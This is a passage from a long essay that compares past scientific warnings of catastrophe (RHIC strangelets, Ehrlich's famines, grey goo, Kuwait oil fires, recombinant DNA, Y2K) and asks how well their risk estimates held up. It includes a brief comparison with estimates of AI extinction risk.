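In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues quickly dismissed two of the scenarios. Gravity in the collisions would be about 10²² times too weak to make a black hole. If a collision could change empty space into a different, lethal state, cosmic rays (fast particles from space) would have done so long ago somewhere in the part of the universe that can affect us.

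The physicists gave most of their attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter rich in strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat the process until it had consumed the planet. This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the stable form were negatively charged, and the collider could make it. The physicists thought each condition unlikely, especially the last, because a strangelet is cold and fragile while the collisions are extremely hot. By one estimate that they considered generous, making a representative dangerous strangelet would take about 10⁴⁶ collisions, and they expected RHIC to produce 2 × 10¹¹ over ten years.

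They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron in the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times in five billion years without destroying it. But a strangelet made on the Moon would usually be moving fast and would break up against other nuclei before it came to rest. Under one plausible model, allowing for this reduces the number of useful collisions by a factor of a million, to 10²². If each had a chance p of producing a dangerous strangelet that survived, there would have been about 10²²p of them on the Moon. Since there seem to have been none, p should not be much above 10⁻²². Over RHIC's lifetime total of 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the risk should therefore not be much above 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

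That figure assumes that iron is as good as gold for making strangelets, and that the lower energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator are enough. Nuclei as heavy as gold are rare in cosmic rays, and so are the highest energies, so the bound weakens as the comparison gets closer to what RHIC actually does:

| Lunar collisions used for comparison | Upper bound on the risk over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|
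| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energies | 1 (no limit) |

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out a deeper gap in the lunar argument. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a collision could leave a strangelet almost at rest. If strangelets form only when almost at rest relative to the colliding pair, every one made on the Moon would have been travelling at nearly the speed of light and would have broken up. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars and later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a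 few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the probability p to less than 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten years.

This argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second, but less than the millions of years a star takes to form, could do harm at RHIC without leaving any astronomical evidence. Jaffe and colleagues thought such a particle highly contrived. They concluded that no purely observational limit was fully satisfactory and that the case for safety rested on theory.

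### Kent's objection

Kent set aside the theoretical arguments and asked whether the observational bounds were reassuring by themselves, as both groups had first claimed. He multiplied each bound by the world's population of six billion, which gave up to 120 expected deaths for the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and up to 60,000 for the lunar bound of 10⁻⁵. No government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, and Kent argued that a risk with the same number of expected deaths is at least as bad.

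He stressed that these are upper limits. The true risk could be zero, and is zero if current theory is right. But someone who relies on a bound alone has to be willing to proceed even if the risk is as high as the bound.

Some of the original reassurances were plainly wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, RHIC would produce 10¹⁹ collisions in that time. If the chance of a killer strangelet per collision were at their limit of 10⁻¹⁹, the expected number would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven group said that bounds as weak as one in ten thousand left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it, and tightened the bounds tenfold in the revised version.

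Kent then worked out what limit might be consistent with British policy on nuclear waste, which treated a risk above one in a million a year as unacceptable even where an accident would kill only about five people. That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. For a catastrophe that would kill six billion people, the same number of expected deaths corresponds to a yearly risk of roughly 10⁻¹⁵, and Kent proposed that the acceptable risk should be far below that. If future people count equally, and ten billion people at a time live for a hundred years each over the next billion years, 10¹⁷ lives are at stake and the limit falls to far below 10⁻²².

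He admitted that an experiment's benefits might justify a looser limit and that critics found his figures utopian. His proposal raises the awkward question of whether any argument could show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out why such small numbers are hard to defend. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe either happens while the argument is sound or happens while it is flawed, so

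P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying that rule to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. A safety report can supply only P(X|A). If it concludes that the disaster is impossible, as Bethe did, then P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) may still be above zero because of the second term.

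Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks excellent, and we give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times what the report claims, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Lowering the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would leave the total risk almost unchanged. This is why it is hard to interpret the probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, mentioned in a talk about collider risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) pairs his figure with a remark by the physicist Lisa Randall that a low estimate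 of risk is worthless when the doubts about its assumptions are much larger than the estimate.

The example's weak point is that nobody has a good estimate of P(X|not A). If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total probability would be about two in a billion. Finding a mistake in the lunar argument would not make any of the four strangelet conditions more likely, just as a flawed safety proof does not make a bridge likely to fall. Ord and colleagues show that the second term can dominate, but deciding whether it does requires a judgement about the particular danger.

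"Probing the Improbable" cites a study of biomedical papers as evidence of how often arguments fail. The study estimated that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Long arguments have more places to go wrong. Dar and colleagues' calculation takes about 30 steps, and even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that its safety case had ignored a problem with treating our own survival as evidence. Their corrected bound on the risk was still below 10⁻¹² a year. Even Kent's published critique misstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, an error he corrected in 2015.

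The remedy is to find several arguments that would not fail together. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider for using several arguments in this way. The study first argues that any such black holes would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have tested the danger on Earth. If that argument also failed, either the holes would grow too slowly to matter or they would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Real arguments are seldom fully independent, though. Kent notes that the observational bounds for RHIC rely on some of the same theory they are meant to back up.

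Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that the method was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

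### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, American weapons scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in a test called Castle Bravo. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers understood the nuclear physics in general, but their model of the explosion left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. According to Ord and colleagues, that reaction supplied most of the energy.

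The case is good evidence that a capable team can overlook something important in a calculation it has every reason to get right. The ozone models that left out cloud surfaces failed in much the same way. We can learn little from the case about how often this happens, because Ord and colleagues chose it as a striking failure, and nobody has counted the bomb tests that went as predicted.

Bravo gives reason to doubt that a list of reactions is complete, and LA-602 relies on such a list. Bravo is weaker evidence against LA-602's safety factor of 1.6, even though an error of two to four times in the energy released would exceed that factor. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the actual yield, while Konopinski and his colleagues were trying to overstate the fusion rate. LA-602 also considers several reactions besides the main one, and its safety factor applies at a temperature that the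 bombs of the time could not reach over a large enough volume.

### What the physicists had and AI researchers lack

In both cases the physicists agreed on a theory that let them calculate the danger, or at least the quantities that decided it. Teller and Bethe could disagree about whether the air would burn and still use the same equations for radiation and the repulsion between nuclei. An objector to LA-602 had to name a reaction the report had missed or a rate it had underestimated. The theory of strangelets was less complete, but critics could still say which assumption would invalidate which bound on the risk, and physicists could look for a better bound.

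AI researchers have no comparable calculation. AI Impacts noted in 2023 that the field had no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction. The closest thing to such a method in the 2026 warnings is Chan and colleagues' r, which covers only the speed of AI progress. Hubinger's 10% is therefore a different kind of number from the bounds on RHIC.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and people who manage risks routinely have to use rough, contested expert estimates. That is a fair answer to anyone who would ignore a danger until someone can calculate it, but it does not make the rough estimates more accurate.

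The chance that an argument is wrong affects a 10% estimate differently from a one in a billion estimate. Suppose an argument for AI catastrophe has an even chance of being sound, and that the risk is 10% if it is sound and 1% if it isn't. The total risk is 5.5%, so doubt about the argument lowers the estimate here. If someone claims the risk is one in a million, doubt about their argument would raise the estimate. To defend so small a figure, they would need an argument against catastrophe about as reliable as the physicists' argument against igniting the atmosphere, and there is no agreed theory of AI to base one on.

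## Warnings that failed: famine, self-replicating nanomachines and the Kuwait oil fires

The physicists who feared that a bomb would ignite the air settled the question among themselves, and the public heard of it years later. Three other scientists took their warnings straight to the public, and those warnings failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich announced that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned of microscopic machines that could copy themselves and threaten life on Earth. In January 1991 the astronomer Carl Sagan expected smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells to ruin harvests in Asia. Each warning went wrong on a different one of the five claims, though critics of AI warnings tend to cite such failures together.

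### The famines that did not come

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. In the first edition, as quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, he said that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". In the revised edition of 1971, he spread the famines over the 1970s and 1980s and expected at least ten million people to starve in each year of the 1970s.

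He was just as definite about particular countries. He said India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980", as quoted on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap. CathNews NZ's *The unrealised horrors of the population explosion* (2015) reports that he also forecast that 65 million Americans would starve and that England had a fair chance of not existing by 2000.

| Forecast | Outcome |
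|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s and 1980s | Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s and probably fewer in the 1980s |
| The world's death rate rises substantially | It fell from roughly 13 per thousand in the late 1960s to under 10 by 1990 |
| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | India had over 150 million more people than in 1968, and its wheat harvest had nearly doubled |
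| 65 million Americans starve | The United States had no famine |

Critics sometimes also cite a prediction that American life expectancy would drop to 42 by 1980. American Vision, a partisan site, quotes it from the article "Eco-Catastrophe!" But Ehrlich wrote that article as an imaginary history of the future, so it is a poor guide to what he expected.

The forecast of ten million deaths a year is also less wrong than it looks. Ehrlich cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year, and he pointed out that hungry people usually die of a disease that takes hold as they weaken. If those deaths count as starvation, the forecast could come true without hunger getting any worse. The forecast about the death rate can't be defended this way, because it covers deaths from all causes.

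Ehrlich's argument was mostly arithmetic. Population was growing by 2% a year, which doubles it in 35 years, and world food production had failed to grow in 1966 and again in 1969. If both trends continued, food per person would fall. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* describes the method as extending current trends and assuming that people's behavior won't change.

Plant breeders had developed short-stemmed varieties of wheat and rice that put more of their growth into grain and could take heavy doses of fertiliser without falling over. Farmers adopted them quickly where they had water and fertiliser. Between 1968 and 1990 the world's cereal yield per hectare rose by about two-thirds, while population grew by about half. Women also had fewer children, from about five each in the late 1960s to little more than three by 1990, although Ehrlich had seen "no sign" of such a change in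 most poor countries.

Ehrlich knew about the new varieties, but wrote that even the people most involved with them thought they could delay famine by only a decade or two. He later conceded that he had underestimated them, and said that falling birth rates, which his book had urged, had also helped prevent famine. That would make this partly a case of averted harm, but he had ruled out this defence in advance by writing that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Population did keep growing and put pressure on food supplies, but he was wrong about the fifth claim, that nothing would stop the harm.

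### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome shortages, offered to bet Ehrlich that any resources Ehrlich chose would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put $200 on each metal, according to Voronoi, and agreed to compare inflation-adjusted prices in September 1980 with those in September 1990. If the total rose, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would.

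HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* reports that the price of the metals in Ehrlich's bet fell by 36% in real terms. On a stake of $1,000, that is about $360 in 1980 money, or $576.07 after inflation, the amount of the cheque Ehrlich sent in October 1990.

Most textbooks on environmental economics tell this story, and some commentators treat it as proof that scarcity is no problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet with the same five metals over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade he and Simon happened to choose was one of the 15 worst for his side. Metal prices also respond to recessions, cartels, wars and speculation, any of which can hide a change in scarcity for ten years.

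These results don't vindicate Ehrlich either. The 99 periods overlap so heavily that they contain only about ten separate decades, and winning six out of ten is close to chance. The winner also depends on how prices are measured. HumanProgress, whose writers favour Simon, counted how long people had to work to buy the metals and found that Simon would have won more often than Ehrlich.

The bet was about metals, but Ehrlich's famous forecast was about food, so direct measures of human welfare are much better evidence against him than metal prices. Simon wanted to use such measures in a second bet, but the two men could not agree on terms. According to the figures in *Truth Serum*, Simon would have won on nearly all of those measures. Food supply per head rose, and life expectancy went from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018.

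### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded as planned. An assembler that could build almost anything could build another assembler. In his example, each machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so one machine becomes about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if their raw materials lasted that long. The resulting fear that such machines might escape and consume the living world became known as "grey goo".

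Around 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, expected molecular manufacturing within about ten years. It wanted severe restrictions that would keep the technology under the control of a single international body.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the machines were impossible. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need fingers to control each atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In their exchange of letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, he said assemblers would position whole molecules and, like enzymes, would not need fingers.

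Smalley then asked what would do the work of the enzymes. He objected that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, only conveyors and positioning devices under computer control. He argued that bringing the right molecules together in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, and that the products anyone could make reliably this way would form "a very, very short list".

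Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, and Smalley asked a good question about which reactions would work, which only experiments could answer. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that Smalley's objections apply to building by position, not to self-replication, which bacteria already do. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, but even if that was true, it was no reason to expect the machines by 2015.

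Drexler compared his studies to the calculations about chain reactions that preceded the wartime bomb project. But physicists in January 1939 lacked one crucial number, which they measured within weeks, whereas Drexler's route had many stages. Chemists would first make molecular machines that worked in liquid, then use them to gain limited control over where reactions took place, then use that control to build better machines, repeating the process as the machines improved. Physics might show that the last machine would work, but predicting when it would be built required knowing how many stages there were and how long each would take, and no researchers had got far enough to know. Drexler reminded Smalley of his own earlier remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take.

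In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned that ordinary nanoparticles might be toxic. By then Drexler had retreated from his own warning. He had told Smalley that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center, argued that manufacturers would have no need for machines that could replicate uncontrollably. They no longer saw an accident as a serious worry, though they thought someone might still build such machines on purpose.

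More than twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so the predicted date was wrong. Drexler himself abandoned the warning about accidental harm. Whether such machines are physically possible is still an open question.

### Smoke over Kuwait

Sagan's forecast came from nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would darken and chill the planet. He and four colleagues published it in the journal *Science* in 1983, and more than 10 million Americans received a popular version with their Sunday newspapers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. The science writer Carl Zimmer (1992) explained the steps. Bombs set cities on fire, and the heat drives black smoke upwards. Sunlight warms the smoke and lifts it further, a process called self-lofting. If the smoke reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds,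 it stays there for months and spreads around the globe. The interiors of continents could cool by as much as 39°C.

The amount of soot that does the damage is a product of four quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = (fuel burned) × (soot per tonne of fuel) × (share that rain fails to remove) × (share that rises high enough)

If any of these factors is close to zero, there is no nuclear winter. The modellers assumed that oily soot would repel water, so that 75 to 90% of it would stay in the air. Their model also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to bring in warmth from the oceans. Three-dimensional models later predicted milder cooling. In 1984 Sagan went further than any of the models and raised the possibility of human extinction. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation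 of science to the public", a remark that *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes with approval.

On 22 January 1991, as Iraqi forces began to set Kuwait's wells alight, Sagan said on the television programme *Nightline* that he expected effects "very similar" to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a year without a summer. He worried most about the Asian monsoon. Each summer the Tibetan plateau heats up and the air above it rises, drawing in moist ocean air that brings rain. Smoke that cooled the plateau by a degree or so might have stopped the rain and left hundreds of millions of people without a harvest.

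The fires did darken and cool the region. Kuwait was sometimes 11°C colder than normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. But the monsoon arrived at full strength. *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (Dallas Morning News, 1992) reported that the atmospheric scientist Peter Hobbs had concluded that the smoke neither warmed nor cooled the globe. The smoke would have had to rise 11 to 13 kilometres to act like the smoke of a nuclear war, but it never rose above about 6.

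The smoke stayed low partly because the fires were too weak and too far apart. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at a California think tank, estimated that each well gave off about 300 megawatts, and the wells were roughly a kilometre apart. That is about 300 watts per square metre, a third of the power of strong sunshine. A burning city releases far more heat over the same area. The smoke was also only about half as dark as expected, because some wells gave off white smoke that may have contained salt or water vapour, so sunlight did not warm it enough to make it rise. The particles also mixed with water instead of repelling it, which probably helped rain wash them out. Firefighters put out the last burning well on 6 November 1991, though some early estimates had allowed three years.

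Sagan was right that the wells would burn and that smoke can cool the ground beneath it. But the smoke did not rise as he expected, and without that one step the effects could not have reached the scale he predicted.

### Where nuclear winter stands

The Kuwait fires cast doubt on some of the numbers in the theory of nuclear winter, especially how dark smoke is and how quickly rain removes it. They did not test the theory as a whole, because they produced less than 1% of the smoke that the modellers expected from a full nuclear war and none of them resembled a firestorm in a city. Later evidence also supports self-lofting, in which smoke rises as the sun warms it. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 that reached the stratosphere and then kept rising in this way.

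*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), a committee report requested by the US Congress, follows the chain from the choice of targets to the effects on food and society. It finds especially large uncertainty about what burns and what it emits, and about how people respond. The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no estimate of the cooling. It said that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has, and it proposed scenarios ranging from one detonation to 2,000. How much of the soot would be removed by rain is still a major unknown, more than thirty years after the Kuwait fires.

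Scientists broadly agree that a large mass of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet substantially. They disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there, and Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that their views follow their employers. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the American weapons laboratories mostly do not. Ross sees an institutional interest behind the laboratories' doubts, though he accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Short of a nuclear war, the warning of nuclear winter cannot be scored as right or wrong until someone better measures the smoke from large urban fires.

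### What people could have known at the time

The Kuwait warning was the easiest of the three to doubt, because other forecasts were available. A week before the fires began, oil engineers told the Los Angeles Times, in *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded*, that the wells would burn at most two million barrels a day, less than the Los Angeles area used. Small expected most of the smoke to rise only about three kilometres. British and German teams with more detailed models predicted local cooling and a normal monsoon. Many meteorologists thought the gloomier predictions nearly preposterous, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires*. These other forecasts were imperfect, and Zimmer reports that nobody foresaw how the smoke would behave in water. But they showed that Sagan's forecast depended on how high the smoke would rise, and that experts disagreed about this.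 Sagan had about two minutes on *Nightline*, and his colleague Richard Turco later complained that in such interviews "all the contingencies get dropped out".

Nobody in 2005 could point to an expert calculation that put assemblers in 2030 instead of 2015, but there was nothing to base such a calculation on, and that should have lowered confidence. Physicists at IBM had moved single atoms across a cold surface in 1989, which showed that precise positioning was possible. A forecast of ten years, however, required a series of intermediate machines, each arriving roughly on time. A reader could have asked which of these machines already worked. After almost two decades of theory, they were still mostly designs and computer simulations.

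The evidence against Ehrlich was partly in his own book. He reported that food production did not grow in 1969 largely because rich countries had deliberately cut back after producing more grain the year before than they could sell. So the world's farmers could have grown more food, but the hungry lacked the money to buy it. He also noted that rising prices had led farmers to cultivate poorer land, a kind of response his forecast left out. By the time he revised the book in 1971, Indian farmers had brought in three record wheat harvests in a row.

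## Warnings followed by precautions: recombinant DNA and the year 2000 computer problem

Sagan's forecast was easy to check because the monsoon arrived while hundreds of oil wells were still burning. A warning is much harder to judge when people act on it. In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some of their experiments for fear of creating new diseases, and in the late 1990s governments and companies spent about $300 billion repairing computers that might fail in the year 2000. Neither disaster happened. Some people credit the precautions, and others think there was little to prevent.

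### Why a quiet outcome proves little

Suppose an onlooker thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and that the precautions would prevent the harm 80% of the time. The chance that no harm occurs is then 80% if the danger is real and 100% if it isn't. When no harm occurs, the probability that the danger was real falls only from 50% to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. With perfect precautions it would stay at 50%, so the onlooker learns less from the absence of harm when the precautions are better.

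Suppose a neighbouring country took no precautions, and that a real danger would have harmed it 95 times in 100. If that country also escapes harm, the probability that the danger was real falls from 50% to 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. Places that did little are therefore the most useful evidence, provided they were exposed. Often they weren't, because they had less of the technology or someone else's precautions protected them.

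Small failures also help, since they show that the feared process can happen, though they don't show how far it would have spread. Sometimes investigators can test the hazard directly, as chemists did with chlorine and ozone. If people relax their precautions and no harm follows, the precautions were probably not what had kept them safe.

### The biologists' pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different sources joined together in a laboratory. Typically, a biologist inserts a gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry, and the bacteria copy the gene each time they divide. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor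 Laboratory in New York State, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

Some evidence about SV40 already existed because the virus had contaminated polio vaccine given to several million people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that scientists who met in January 1973 found no sign of a change in those people's cancer rates, although a fuller search was still needed. By that summer, however, new enzymes had made it easy to join DNA from almost any two organisms, and the worry extended beyond SV40.

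In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

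The fear was that altered bacteria would escape, survive outside the laboratory, settle in people's guts, and either make something harmful there or pass the new gene to other bacteria. Nobody knew how likely most of these steps were.

### What Asilomar claimed

About 150 scientists from more than a dozen countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that their ignorance of the hazards had compelled them to advise considerable caution. They gave no probability or date for an epidemic, and they said that later research might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less likely than they suspected.

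Biologists in 1975 warned that they did not know how dangerous recombinant DNA work was, a much weaker claim than Ehrlich's that famine was certain. Years without an epidemic cannot refute their claim. A critic would have to show that the biologists already had enough evidence to rule the danger out.

Critics at the meeting did have some evidence. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, and his colleague William Smith presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* most common in laboratories, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Anderson also asked the group that had drafted the rules for plasmids which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They conceded that they had too little experience. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such evidence. So the molecular biologists lacked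 some knowledge that other scientists already had.

The conference agreed that most experiments should resume, with containment matched to their estimated risk. A few were to wait, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with genes for toxins. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause but now wanted it to end without the proposed restrictions.

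AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2007 that he and the other organisers "overestimated the risks" but had no data, and that it was sensible to be prudent. In 2015 he said that the committee's members had privately believed there was probably "little or no risk", though nobody could say it was zero. The two remarks are compatible, since even a low estimate can be too high. But he made the second one forty years after the 1975 statement, when the outcome was known, so the earlier statement is better evidence of what the organisers were willing to defend at the time.

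### Loosening the rules

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary hospital laboratory practice to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. The guidelines also set levels of biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, such as strains that needed nutrients scarce in nature.

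The NIH could impose these rules only on institutions it funded. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several meant to bind private companies as well, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted experiments at Harvard and MIT that required tighter containment for some months while a board of residents, none of whom knew the subject beforehand, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board recommended letting the work continue under the NIH rules with a few additions.

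In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, had welcomed the pause in 1974 with a 16-page memorandum that argued for stricter limits. By the workshop, Curtiss (1977) regarded experiments with K-12 as harmless and wanted the NIH to relax its requirements. Berg had changed his mind too, and opposed new legislation.

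In December 1978, the NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some. It then revised the guidelines about every three months as evidence came in.

The safety record alone could not have justified that first change. By about 1978 scientists had completed some 250 investigations without known harm. If each had the same chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing none in n investigations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit for p of 3/n, or about 1% for 250 investigations. Nobody would accept a 1% chance of an epidemic from each research project. The case for relaxing the rules therefore depended on knowledge of the bacterium itself, particularly evidence that K-12 could not settle in a healthy gut.

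Direct tests supported it, although their design is open to criticism. The historian Susan Wright found that some of the scientists who planned them wanted what one called a "slick New York Times kind of experiment" and worried about the political effect of testing known pathogens. According to Grist, she also charged that some test animals still developed tumours, and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal.

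The charge of concealment seems overstated, because the NIH team published its main experiments in *Science* in 1979. The team put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened K-12. Mice given the live bacteria did not become infected, though some preparations of the joined DNA were infectious on their own. The result was good evidence that the bacteria were an effective barrier, but weaker evidence that recombinant DNA was harmless in any form. Wright's quotations are still a good reason not to rest the whole case on tests run by people who wanted to resume their research.

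Much stronger evidence came after the NIH relaxed its rules. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, reported that most such experiments were unregulated and that some had become school exercises. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counted hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years, with no documented hazard to public health. For 100 million similar experiments without harm, the 3/n upper limit on the risk per experiment is three in 100 million. The experiments were not all similar, and the limit is of little use for judging rare kinds of work, but the early precautions probably don't explain why people remained safe long after most of them were lifted. Biologists also learned that species exchange genes in nature, so the laboratory technique was less novel than it had seemed.

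The alarm over ordinary gene cloning was almost certainly false. It is less clear whether the experiments that worried people most would have been safe. Berg had imagined scientists using many strains of *E. coli*, including some that could live in the gut, but the guidelines steered them towards K-12 and weakened versions of it. Nobody knows what would have happened if laboratories had freely put toxin genes into hardier strains.

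Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines, argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of harm, because the participants could not have known about it. He is right about whether they decided well, but the later record is still evidence about whether the danger was real. Berg's remark in 2007 makes the same distinction. The precautions paused some experiments for about seven months and then made many more inconvenient for several years. That seems reasonable, given that the possible harm was an epidemic and experts could not yet rule it out.

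### The two-digit year

Nobody needed a new theory to understand the year 2000 problem, also called Y2K. Programmers had saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1999 became 99 and 2000 became 00. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1960 did this:

In 1999: 99 − 60 = 39

In 2000: 00 − 60 = −60

The program might then stop, reject the record, or drop the minus sign and treat the person as 60. Similar errors could affect interest payments, expiry dates and any list sorted by year.

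Engineers could test for the year 2000 problem by setting a spare machine's clock forward, and many programs did fail. The fault was therefore indisputably real, but people disagreed about how many important systems contained it, whether failures would spread from one system to another, and how quickly staff could repair them. In the most alarming forecasts, power grids and banks failed together.

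The research firm IDC estimated that the world spent about $308 billion preparing for the year 2000 problem, including $134 billion in the United States. It put American spending on repairs in 2000 and 2001 at another $13 billion. These totals are rough, partly because many companies also replaced old equipment they would soon have replaced anyway.

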